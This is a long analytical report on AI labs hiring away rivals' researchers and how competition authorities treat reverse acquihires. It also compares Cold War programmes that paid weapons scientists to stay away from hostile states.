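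It is unclear how many researchers Meta gained. Zuckerberg named 11 recruits in an internal memo at the end of June 2025, and Keenable's lists of reported moves give different totals. One member of TBD Lab, the small team at the centre of the effort, stayed for less than a month, and two others who were reported to have left had never started work there. Meta confirmed this to The Verge, whose article techyes republished. Axios reports that several more of the prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

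Meta also lost established staff. The Next Web (2026) reports 600 job cuts in Meta's older research group and the departure of the company's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, after 12 years. LeCun left to start an AI company. Counting only arrivals would therefore overstate what Meta gained, and its reorganisation helped create another possible competitor.

The first important result came in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal, when Meta released Muse Spark. In Meta's own tests, the model scored 42.8% on difficult health questions, compared with 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It also scored 74.8% on a web research test, compared with 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as *Life After Llama* reports. These were narrow leads on two tests that Meta chose to publish, but they were a clear recovery from Llama 4.

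Meta did not take the overall lead. In July it released an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1, which still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one measure of coding, according to Fortune (2026). By then, those rivals had also released stronger models.

The recruitment drive probably helped Meta catch up, but good researchers don't guarantee success, and Meta also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure. It changed its leaders, staff, data supplier and computing budget at about the same time, so no one can tell from its results how much the new researchers contributed. A better test would compare Meta with a company that increased its computing power just as fast while recruiting less aggressively, but no close match exists.

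Tulloch's departure shows that high pay can keep a researcher long enough to finish a major project, but not necessarily for the full term of an offer. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch delayed leaving until the company had launched its new Muse models and assistant. He stayed about 11 months, less than a fifth of the six years in the reported offer. The Wall Street Journal says he is going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed this when The Next Web wrote about it.

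Meta was already hiring replacements. Two weeks before the news about Tulloch, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, would join Meta and report to Wang. Meta can absorb the loss of one famous researcher more easily than a small company can, as long as it is willing to keep paying to hire others.

### Thinking Machines Lab

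Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several colleagues from OpenAI. In July, before the company had released a product, investors put in about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion.

Meta tried to buy the company, but Murati refused. Meta then hired Tulloch in October 2025, and by April 2026 it had taken five members of the founding team. Ilya Sutskever, another former OpenAI leader and the founder of Safe Superintelligence, also turned down an offer from Meta, which then hired his startup's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

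In Bar-Isaac and colleagues' model, owners agree to sell for less because of the threat of poaching. Meta did start poaching, but Murati and Sutskever still chose not to sell, perhaps because they expected their companies to be worth far more later. The simple model leaves out such expectations.

In January 2026, OpenAI also announced that it was rehiring Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, co-founders of Thinking Machines, and Sam Schoenholz, a founding researcher there. Murati had dismissed Zoph the same day, and the two companies gave different accounts of why. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two more researchers were leaving by the next day, one of them for OpenAI.

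A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, had seen a chance to hamper Thinking Machines' fundraising. The company was in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and investors dislike seeing founders leave. If this is right, much of the value of these hires to OpenAI came from damaging a competitor.

The evidence for this motive is weak because it comes from one unnamed person who was in touch with staff at Thinking Machines but, as far as the article shows, had no part in OpenAI's decision. The same person said the departures had more to do with money, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Kahn and Goldman note that the three would report to Simo rather than to OpenAI's head of research. That could mean Simo had acted opportunistically, or that the three wanted to work on products.

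People had other reasons to leave. A large company could offer more cash, more computing power, and shares that were easier to sell or closer to a stock-market listing. Thinking Machines had released only Tinker, a tool for adapting existing models. The lack of a clear product plan frustrated some employees, although the former researcher said the company had since dealt with this.

Meta put Tulloch on its most important model-building team. OpenAI reportedly rehired Lilian Weng, a fourth co-founder who left Thinking Machines in the summer of 2026, to work on AI systems that help to improve later ones. These jobs suggest that the companies wanted the researchers' work, since companies that were only hoarding talent might have given them minor work. The companies could also have wanted to deprive a competitor of them.

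OpenAI did not keep Zoph and Metz for long. CNA's *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* reports that Zoph moved to Google DeepMind in August 2026 as a vice-president of research. He had previously worked at Google for six years.

| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines for | Stayed about | Then went to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, October 2025 | 11 months | Anthropic, reportedly |
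| Barret Zoph | OpenAI, January 2026 | 7 months | Google DeepMind |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, January 2026 | 7 months | Meta |

The three helped found one company, then took what they knew to several of its largest competitors. OpenAI paid to get two of them back, but within eight months both were working for other rivals.

Thinking Machines survived, and by spring 2026 it had more than quadrupled in size to about 130 employees and poached staff from other companies, according to NDTV Profit. Its new chief technology officer, Soumith Chintala, came from Meta, where he had created PyTorch, a widely used programming framework for AI. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, an open-weights model anyone can access* that the company released the model in July.

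A second-generation model followed in November. The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* quotes the company as saying the model far surpasses earlier ones on an index that combines many tests. Losing four co-founders did not stop the company from building models, though it might have progressed faster with its original team.

The effect on Thinking Machines Lab's fundraising is harder to judge. By September 2026 the company was discussing a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. That was more than three times its July 2025 valuation but less than the $50 billion it was discussing before OpenAI's hires. The departures may have delayed the funding and lowered the valuation, but investors could also have become more cautious because the company had little revenue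 or because competing models had improved. In November it was preparing to raise $5 billion, and a third of its team had left, according to Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

### What buyers gained and rivals lost

The cases differ in whether the hiring company became more capable, whether another company became less capable, and how long either effect lasted.

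| Case | Gain to the company that hired | Loss to the company that people left | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | Leaders and staff for its own models | Gave up building frontier models | Inflection has not returned to the race |
| Amazon and Adept | A laboratory and a browser agent | Lost most of its team | Luan stayed about 20 months |
| Google and Character.AI | A co-leader for Gemini | Gave up training frontier models | Shazeer stayed about 22 months |
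| Google and Windsurf | A team that helped build a coding tool | Lost its founders, but the product survived | Cognition took over within days |
| Meta's recruitment drive | A competitive model, though not the leading one | Large labs replaced the people they lost | Tulloch stayed about 11 months |
| OpenAI and Thinking Machines | The return of experienced researchers | Lost founders but later released two models | Zoph and Metz stayed about 7 months |

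Buyers usually gained something they could use, at least for a time. Small companies that lost most of their technical staff at once suffered the most lasting damage. Inflection and Character.AI stopped competing to build frontier models, while Thinking Machines lost people gradually and had enough money to replace them. This fits Jaravel and colleagues' finding that some of a team's value disappears when it breaks up.

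Weakening a small company is different from keeping its staff from a strong rival. Microsoft, for example, may have cared less about Inflection than about another large company hiring Suleyman. The deals were less successful at keeping people from rivals, since Shazeer joined OpenAI after 22 months and Zoph joined Google after seven. A delay can still be valuable when models improve every few months, but a buyer that pays as if it will keep a researcher from rivals permanently is paying too much.

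Hiring people to keep them from a rival can still work if they later leave, depending on where they go. If the frontier developer hires the six to keep them from the foreign firm and one of them later joins another American company, the developer has lost an employee but still kept that person from the foreign firm. If the developer had hired them to weaken that American company, the same move would be a failure. Moves among Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are therefore poor evidence about whether hiring can keep skills from a hostile state.

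These histories, like the lists of moves reported in the news, give too much weight to famous people. Kim's main analysis, by contrast, excludes founders and the earliest employees. Neither kind of evidence shows how many of the roughly 30 researchers who joined Google with Shazeer are still there.

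## How competition authorities treat these deals

Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff without first notifying American regulators. Fridman points out that Amazon, Google and Meta then used much the same structure. Merger law applies when a company acquires shares or assets. Hiring people does not involve acquiring shares, so the legal dispute is over whether a whole team, together with a licence to its old employer's technology, counts as an asset.

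### Two American laws

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR Act) requires companies planning a large deal to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait while officials decide whether to look more closely. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that this requirement applies only when the buyer acquires voting shares or assets.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The authorities can sue under Section 7 even if the companies had no duty to report the deal, and even after it has closed.

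The FTC office that handles notifications has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset, whatever the buyer pays for it, according to HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026). Hiring does not require a filing either, even when the recruits are key staff. A company could therefore pay billions for a non-exclusive licence, hire the startup's leaders and report nothing. But a federal regulation requires the authorities to disregard any device that companies use to avoid the duty to notify, and to judge the deal by its substance.

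### Britain's ruling on Inflection

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the first competition authority to publish a decision on an acquihire, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Microsoft/Inflection Sets the Roadmap for CMA Analysis of "Acquihire" Transactions* (2024). British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and an enterprise can be any part of a business's activities, so the CMA did not have to decide whether people are assets.

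The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting people and buying technology separately on the open market and, if so, whether the extra value came from those people and that technology having already worked together.

The six researchers are worth 60 million to the frontier developer. Suppose six equally skilled strangers would be worth only 35 million. The other 25 million comes from the method the six developed and their experience of working together, so under this test a developer that hired them all would probably be acquiring an enterprise. If it hired only one, it would look much more like an ordinary employer.

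Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Each employee had chosen individually whether to resign, no job offer depended on how many others accepted, and some people stayed or went elsewhere. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and remained free to license its technology to others. Microsoft said it took a licence only so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued.

The CMA was more interested in the result. Almost the whole team had moved, with its projects and ways of working intact, and could start on Microsoft's products immediately. Microsoft had also paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring, and it made the job offers only after they agreed. Some of those who left had to help Inflection's new staff for a while. The CMA concluded that, even without the licence, the team and its know-how would have been enough to count as an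 enterprise.

The CMA could review the deal only if it also met a size threshold. Inflection's UK sales were too small, so the CMA used the companies' combined share of visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of visits, well above the 25% threshold, although Inflection contributed no more than 5%. The total included ChatGPT because the CMA treated OpenAI as part of Microsoft for this purpose. A buyer without such a large chatbot business might have avoided review.

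The CMA found that it could review the deal, then cleared it in September 2024 without a longer investigation. Pi had few users and had failed to keep adding more. Competitors did not see its selling point, emotional intelligence, as much of a threat and thought they could copy it if customers wanted it. Potential business customers saw nothing that made Inflection's models more attractive than established alternatives.

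Investors had been more optimistic about Inflection. An article published by the National Association of Attorneys General in September 2026 describes it as a formidable early entrant that had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation less than a year before the deal. The CMA had better evidence of how the business was doing, including internal documents and the views of Inflection's rivals. But it compared the deal with Inflection carrying on as before, and did not consider whether another large company would otherwise have hired the team or how the deal affected competition for staff. The ruling is therefore little evidence of how much it was worth to Microsoft to keep these people from its rivals.

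### Washington takes an interest

American officials began looking into these deals at about the same time. The FTC opened an investigation into the Inflection deal in 2024 and an informal inquiry into Amazon's deal with Adept. By May 2025 the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI.

On 16 January 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson announced a wider review of acquihires to make sure they were not a way to avoid merger review, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Other Antitrust Ghost Stories*.

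Senators including Elizabeth Warren wrote to both authorities on 4 February. In their letter on the U.S. Senate's website (2026), they called Meta's deal with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq "de facto mergers". They urged officials to block or reverse any that broke the law, and cited the regulation against avoidance. They also feared the deals would raise prices and discourage innovation.

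In March an FTC official warned that companies hiring a rival's workers en masse in high-value deals might violate both the HSR Act and the Clayton Act if they failed to file (Kowarski 2026, *Reverse acqui-hires may require US notification, FTC official warns*). A week later the commission's top antitrust official said the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*). These warnings are hard to reconcile with the long-held view of the FTC's notification office, so a company planning such a deal can no longer be confident that it has nothing to report.

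### Nvidia and Groq

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia could test these warnings. Nvidia dominates the market for chips that train AI models, and Groq designs chips for inference, the computing a trained model does each time someone uses it. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, along with its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff.

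CNA's *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* puts the deal's value at $17 billion, while the senators' letter gives $20 billion. Either figure is more than twice Groq's last valuation of about $7 billion. The premium over that valuation could reflect how much Groq's designs would improve Nvidia's products, or how much Nvidia wanted to keep the designers from another chipmaker. The National Law Review notes that important terms of the licence are unknown, and so is whether Nvidia gained any say in how Groq is run.

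The Justice Department opened its inquiry soon after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*. It is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid review, a separate question from whether the deal harmed competition. The department would have to argue that the licence and the hiring together amounted to a purchase of assets. Nvidia could reply that it relied on the notification office's long-held view.

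In September 2026, the two people said that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and that it might still find no wrongdoing. If a fine were the only penalty, Nvidia would keep the staff and the technology and would in effect have paid more for them.

The argument about competition is that Groq could have challenged Nvidia in inference, which will account for more than half of AI computing work by 2030, according to a McKinsey forecast the senators cite. The licence is non-exclusive, but in a second letter, quoted by HSF Kramer, Warren and her fellow senator Richard Blumenthal argued that other companies would now have less reason to license Groq's technology, because Groq would fall behind without its key employees.

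Nvidia's spokesman defended the deal as part of a system that rewards entrepreneurs and lets workers pursue their dreams. Groq still sells cloud computing, and in August it announced that it was raising $350 million. But Nvidia planned to be one of the investors, so Groq's survival is weak evidence that Nvidia still faces an independent rival.

### Can a team be an asset?

David Wong argues in *An Acquisition by Another Name*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, that Section 7 can cover these deals. The National Law Review summarises his argument. Section 7 covers acquisitions of assets, and much of an AI startup's value lies in its people and their know-how. Wong reasons that a larger company that hires the startup's leaders and core technical team has acquired economically significant assets, even though the startup remains legally independent. In his view, the authorities should then be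 able to ask whether the transfer may substantially lessen competition.

Wong's argument would give the authorities grounds to sue over a team hire only if the hire threatened competition. Similarly, in Britain, the CMA decided that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise and then cleared the deal. Fridman's parallel argument about the HSR Act would give the authorities notice before a deal closed. No court has settled the question.

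Even if a court agreed with Wong, the authorities would have to show what a startup with few sales might have become. The article from the National Association of Attorneys General cites older merger cases that could be of some help. In *General Dynamics*, the Supreme Court looked beyond a coal company's past production because its reserves were mostly exhausted or already promised to customers, so its sales overstated its strength as a future competitor. Sales could understate the future strength of an AI startup with an excellent team and no product.

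In a 2023 case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, an appeals court accepted that companies developing tests for many cancers were already competing, even though only one had started selling a test. The same reasoning could apply to laboratories racing to build a new kind of AI model.

A buyer's internal messages may also show why it wanted a startup. In its case against Facebook's purchase of Instagram, the FTC quoted Mark Zuckerberg as writing that "what we're really buying is time", which is close to a definition of denial value in a fast-moving industry. The FTC lost at trial, years after the purchase, because the judge found that TikTok and YouTube had come to offer similar services. Delay makes it harder for authorities to know what would have happened without a deal.

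### Objections to merger review

People have a right to change jobs, and a review that delays a team's move could harm them in some of the same ways as a noncompete. Officials could limit this harm by reviewing only deals in which a buyer hires most of a team and also pays its employer. Even then, some researchers would have to wait while lawyers argued about the payment. Hannah Pittock objects to an assumption behind much of this debate as outdated, namely that hiring is a harmless agreement between a worker selling labour and an employer buying it.

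Investors also need a way to get their money back. Suppose a startup costs 10 million to fund and has a 10% chance of a stock-market listing that returns 60 million to investors and a 30% chance of a sale that returns 20 million. The expected return is 12 million, so the investment makes sense. If tougher merger enforcement cut the chance of a sale to 10%, the expected return would fall to 8 million, and the startup might never exist.

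This argument assumes that startups do not go public instead when a sale is blocked. Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2025), in *No Exit*, found that tougher enforcement against startup acquisitions under the Biden administration did not lead to more public listings. Competition on the Merits' *Do Reverse Acquihires Really Evade Antitrust Review?* disputes that enforcement became tougher. The argument is also weaker for reverse acquihires, because they leave investors with a smaller share of the gain than ordinary sales do.

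The wording of the law is another obstacle. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Acquihires and Antitrust* argues that concern about these deals is misplaced under existing competition law. In Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*, a panellist who had worked at the FTC said that Section 7 would be challenging to apply. He thought the best fits were the merger guidelines on removing potential competitors, restricting rivals' access to inputs and entrenching a dominant company. He thought the guideline on partial ownership, which the senators had cited, was probably irrelevant because the buyer usually gets no voting shares.

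Defenders also deny that the deals escape scrutiny. Competition on the Merits expresses confidence that officials examined the Inflection, Character.AI and Groq deals even though nobody had filed a merger notification. On this view, the buyer gains speed and an easier defence. Judges may accept a prediction of harm before a deal closes, but afterwards they tend to want evidence of actual harm.

That advantage is still large for a company hiring AI researchers. A few months' head start can matter a great deal, and no authority can order people to return to their old jobs and work as they did before.

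It is harder to establish whether avoiding review is the main purpose. Microsoft told the CMA that it never wanted to buy Inflection outright, because it already had a chatbot and had no use for Pi's users or brand. The CMA found that internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some showed additional motives, which the CMA redacted from its published decision.

### Agreeing to slow down

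Competition law creates a different problem for developers that would rather cooperate than hire away each other's staff. If several labs agreed to delay new models, customers would have fewer products to choose from. An agreement made for safety could look much like one made for profit, and could serve both purposes.

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported versions of the idea (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had already tried to write an exemption into law.

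Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of other officials. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for safety work and offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption and that AI companies do not have to coordinate to make safe products.

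Kanter's last point is the most doubtful. A company can test its own product without consulting a competitor, but in Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule covering every lab. If that is right, some safety measures require coordination, though that alone would not justify letting the largest labs set the rule.

Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity as a possible model. It reassured companies that they could share technical information about attacks and defences, as long as they avoided subjects such as prices, output and strategic plans. Two labs could probably follow it when warning each other about a new way of bypassing their models' safeguards. An agreement that neither would release a stronger model before June falls outside that reassurance, because it concerns output and plans.

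Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on it but said his team was monitoring the field.

For a developer in the United States, the position in late 2026 is roughly as follows:

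| What the developer does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Hires individual researchers | Lawful, with no merger filing |
| Hires a team and takes a non-exclusive licence | Traditionally no filing, but FTC officials now warn that one may be necessary |
| Buys the whole company | Lawful unless it may substantially lessen competition; large deals require notice |
| Slows its own development | Lawful if it decides independently |
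| Shares technical safety findings with rivals | Probably lawful if the exchange is narrow |
| Agrees with rivals on pace or release dates | Legally risky without an exemption |
| Agrees with rivals not to recruit each other's staff | Probably unlawful |

A developer worried about a close competitor can hire away several of its best people with less legal risk than it would face by agreeing with that competitor to slow down. If it prefers an agreement, it can use a procedure called a business review to ask whether the Justice Department would object to the plan. Mondaq advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, exchange as little commercial information as possible and keep making their own business decisions. Labs that agreed to slow down would struggle to follow the last recommendation, because the purpose of the agreement is to stop each lab from setting its own pace.

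## Surveys and audits of programmes for weapons scientists

There is little evidence from AI on whether hiring a team keeps dangerous skills from a hostile state. Competition authorities instead examine how such hires affect customers and rival companies. Weapons research offers more evidence because governments since 1945 have tried to stop scientists from working for other governments, first by recruiting them and later by paying them to stay where they were.

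### Operation Paperclip

Under Operation Paperclip, the United States brought over more than 1,600 German and Austrian specialists between 1945 and 1959, including Wernher von Braun and much of the team that had built the V-2 rocket. The armed forces wanted their help, at first against Japan. As relations with Moscow worsened, officials also wanted to keep the specialists from working for the Soviet Union.

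On 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and security police rounded up well over 2,000 specialists in occupied Germany and sent them east by train, many with their families. American officials could therefore be fairly sure that the Soviet Union would get any rocket engineer they left behind in the Soviet zone. Even so, denying it German engineers achieved less than they might have hoped. The Soviet Union learned what it could from the Germans it had, sent most of them home during the 1950s, and launched the first satellite in 1957, ahead of von Braun's team.

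President Truman's orders excluded anyone who had been an active Nazi, but officers running the programme rewrote unfavourable security reports to get people in. Arthur Rudolph had managed production at the underground factory where concentration camp prisoners built V-2s and died in their thousands. He later managed the Saturn V moon rocket and stayed in the United States until 1984, when he left to avoid a court case over his wartime role. The calculation for the six researchers leaves out this kind of harm, which arises when an employer stops asking what its recruits have done because it fears a rival.

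### Paying scientists to stay at home

Between 30,000 and 75,000 scientists had worked on the Soviet Union's weapons of mass destruction, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff, 2001), a report for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Many lost their pay or jobs after 1991. Western governments could not have hired them all, so they paid scientists to do peaceful research in their home countries.

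The largest programme was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and others jointly funded. *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000) describes its grant competition, in which former weapons scientists submitted proposals and a board representing the member governments chose among them on scientific, political and security grounds. A sister centre opened in Ukraine in 1995.

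The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), from 1994. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), an American national laboratory proposed each project with a former Soviet institute and, in most later cases, an American company that matched the government's contribution. The money supplemented scientists' salaries in the short term, and the company was supposed to eventually turn the research into a product and create private jobs.

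| Programme | Money | People paid | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, to October 1999 | $231 million | about 24,000 | $9,600 |
| Ukraine centre, to December 1999 | $32 million | over 5,000 | up to $6,400 |
| IPP, to 2007 | $309 million | over 16,770 | up to $18,400 |

The averages overstate what scientists received, because the totals also cover equipment and overheads. IPP's totals also include the American laboratories' costs, which at first took most of the money. A 1999 GAO audit, summarised in Internet Scout's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, found that 63% of IPP's funding had stayed in the United States. Congress then limited the laboratories' share to 35%.

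These programmes were neither clearly absorption nor clearly constraint, because the Western governments did not employ the scientists and could not stop them from leaving. The governments gained some useful research, but they were paying almost entirely to keep rivals from getting the scientists' expertise.

ISTC grants also paid much less than rival offers. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, puts them at about $400 to $700 a month. Senior biologists' salaries averaged $100, when they were paid at all, while Iran reportedly offered up to $5,000. Most of those Iran approached refused, though Russian scientists told the New York Times that at least five colleagues had accepted. Tucker attributes the refusals to a reluctance to leave family and friends for an unfamiliar country, even for more money. That reluctance helps explain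 why a small grant could be enough, but it also suggests that many recipients would have stayed without one.

### Asking scientists whether they would go

Deborah Yarsike Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists to measure the difference the grants made (*Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, 2005).

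*Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, reports that the sample came from 20 institutes, none of them under the Ministry of Atomic Energy, which refused access. The survey therefore missed people at the ministry's nuclear weapons sites and covered scientists elsewhere whose fields could be relevant to weapons. Half of the respondents had received a Western grant, 12% had applied for one without success, and 38% had never applied.

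About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider moving to a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq for work. The question covered jobs in their own fields, which might or might not involve weapons, so a yes did not mean a scientist would knowingly help build a bomb. Those who had done weapons research were as willing as the rest. Women, older scientists and people living near Moscow were less willing.

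Among scientists with a Western grant, 12% would consider such a move, compared with 25% of those without one. The lecture account gives the overall figure as 21%, but two equal groups with these rates would average 18.5%, so the figures must come from slightly different calculations. The gap is still unlikely to be due to sampling chance. The conference version of *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* adds that Russian grants made no such difference. Ball and Gerber concluded that the Western programmes worked and that governments should keep funding them.

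The gap does not prove that the grants changed scientists' minds, because the grants were not assigned at random. A scientist who spoke English, had colleagues in Europe and hoped for a career in international research was more likely to apply for a Western grant, and was probably already less attracted to working in North Korea. ISTC's board also considered security when it chose projects, which could have affected who received grants.

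Comparing successful applicants with unsuccessful ones would remove part of this problem, since both groups wanted Western money. But the lecture account combines the unsuccessful applicants with people who never applied. Even a separate figure would be imprecise, because there were only about 72 unsuccessful applicants. If 25% of them were willing to go, the true rate among similar scientists could plausibly be from 15% to 35%.

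The gap did not appear for Russian grants. This is weak evidence that ability alone does not explain it, because Russian funders presumably also favoured able scientists. But it is also evidence against the idea that money keeps people at home, unless the Russian grants were too small to matter. Contact with Western colleagues may explain the gap, or scientists who already leaned towards the West may have sought Western grants.

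Recipients also had a reason to give the answer the funders wanted. The State Department paid for the survey through its ISTC programme, and according to a White House budget review, Ball worked under contract to the office that managed American policy towards the science centres. The review listed the survey as evidence that the programme was needed. Ball's laboratory also took part in IPP. A scientist hoping for another grant might have hesitated to tell any interviewer about an interest in Iran, though none of this makes the data wrong.

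Saying one would consider a move is also a poor predictor of making one. If a fifth of even 30,000 weapons scientists had been willing to go, there would have been 6,000 potential recruits. Very few cases are known, although spies and secretive governments don't disclose such recruitment. The survey is better evidence of which scientists are more open to an offer than of how many would accept one.

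The same uncertainty affects estimates of value for money. If the grants caused the whole gap of 13 percentage points and each cost $9,600, the ISTC average, the programme would have paid about $74,000 for each scientist who stopped considering a move. If only one in 20 of those scientists would otherwise have left, it paid about $1.5 million for each departure it prevented. That could still be good value if the scientist knew how to make a weapon, but not if the scientist studied soil.

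### What the auditors found

GAO's 2007 audit examined who received IPP payments. The auditors picked 207 of the programme's 929 projects and found usable payment records for 97 of them, covering 6,453 people. To be paid, each participant had to state their weapons experience using a list of codes for subjects such as detonators, missile guidance and the spread of biological agents.

Fifty-four percent of the participants claimed no weapons experience. They received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals. IPP required at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement. Fifteen percent of participants, some of whom also claimed no weapons experience, were born in 1970 or later, so they were at most 21 when the Soviet Union collapsed.

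Some of the errors came from poor checking. One project to find new biological compounds listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152. In another, on straw-fired boilers, only five of the 24 people paid were on the list the Energy Department had approved. An American official was confident that a third project supported former bioweapons scientists, but its Russian leader told the auditors that neither he nor his institute had ever done bioweapons work. The department cancelled the project that month.

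Checking participants' backgrounds was difficult. Russia refused to give ISTC scientists' résumés, and some American laboratory staff relied on personal knowledge because they believed Russian law prevented them from asking about people's backgrounds. GAO's figure for participants without weapons experience could be too high if some hid their experience out of habit or fear, or too low if some exaggerated it to qualify for money.

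Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO visited said IPP money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Many institute officials worried about losing staff to the United States and Western Europe rather than Iran. In such cases, the American programme was helping Russian institutes retain scientists who might have moved to America, although its purpose was to keep them from working for hostile states.

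The job figures were also unreliable. The Energy Department said IPP had helped create 2,790 private jobs, but 898 of these were part-time, and the department depended on companies and institutes to report the jobs honestly. It credited one nuclear fuel project with 510 jobs. Over 400 of those came from a separate Energy Department contract, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

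The department disputed much of this, saying its financial records for all projects showed that most participants had weapons experience and had received most of the money. GAO doubted that officials could have analysed all those records in the time they had to comment. The two sides disagreed less about the money, because in GAO's own sample people who claimed weapons experience received about 60% of the payments.

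The department also defended paying young scientists, since a project might need them to succeed and to attract the older weapons experts. Officials at Livermore argued that weapons knowledge passes from one generation to the next. The survey partly supports this argument, because younger scientists were more open to working in a hostile state. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, which uses the same 602 interviews, found that they were also less likely to feel a duty to society in their work. But a young scientist who has never worked on a weapon has less weapons knowledge to sell. GAO replied that institutes could use the programme as a permanent recruiting tool.

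The department's complaint about sampling is fair. GAO acknowledged that its hand-picked projects could not represent the whole programme. It also had to leave out many older projects, because the department had not collected lists of participants before 2000. The audit is therefore better evidence about IPP after Russia's economy had begun to recover than about the desperate years for which Congress created it. Many of the officials GAO interviewed said the money had been especially useful in the late 1990s.

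The survey and the audit can both be right, because a programme can make scientists less willing to work for hostile states while giving about half its grants to people without weapons experience. Suppose 100 scientists receive grants and 13 lose interest in working for a hostile state, which is the survey's most favourable estimate. If only 46 of the 100 have weapons experience, as in GAO's sample, and the grants affect everyone equally, about six of the 13 have the knowledge that worried Congress.

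The department later made several of the changes GAO wanted. GAO reported that the department had reviewed every payment since 1994, found at least one institute of possible concern and cancelled two projects there. The department also planned to phase out more than 50 lower-priority projects, and its intelligence office began to check participants' backgrounds. By 2011, however, its only published measure of success was how much money other contributors put in, which does not show whether any scientist stayed away from a weapons programme.

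### Paying for the capability one fears

A grant to a weapons scientist can help preserve a weapons laboratory. Suppose an institute can pay a physicist only $100 a month, and the physicist is about to leave for a job in a bank. A Western grant adds $500 a month for part-time civilian research, so the physicist stays and the institute keeps an experienced weapons designer.

The designers of the programmes knew about this risk. A 1996 assessment by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, noted that most ISTC-funded scientists still worked at institutes engaged in weapons work and might be spending some of their time on it. GAO's 1999 audit reported that some scientists in the Energy Department's IPP programme had continued to assist weapons programmes in Russia and other countries. Congress responded by banning IPP payments to people currently working on chemical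 or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them.

According to Issues in Science and Technology, conservative members of Congress made a similar objection to joint research on dangerous diseases, fearing that it would help Russia keep its bioweapons teams intact. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors lose some of their value when their team breaks up. This gives the objection more weight, because a grant that keeps 30 colleagues together preserves more than their individual skills.

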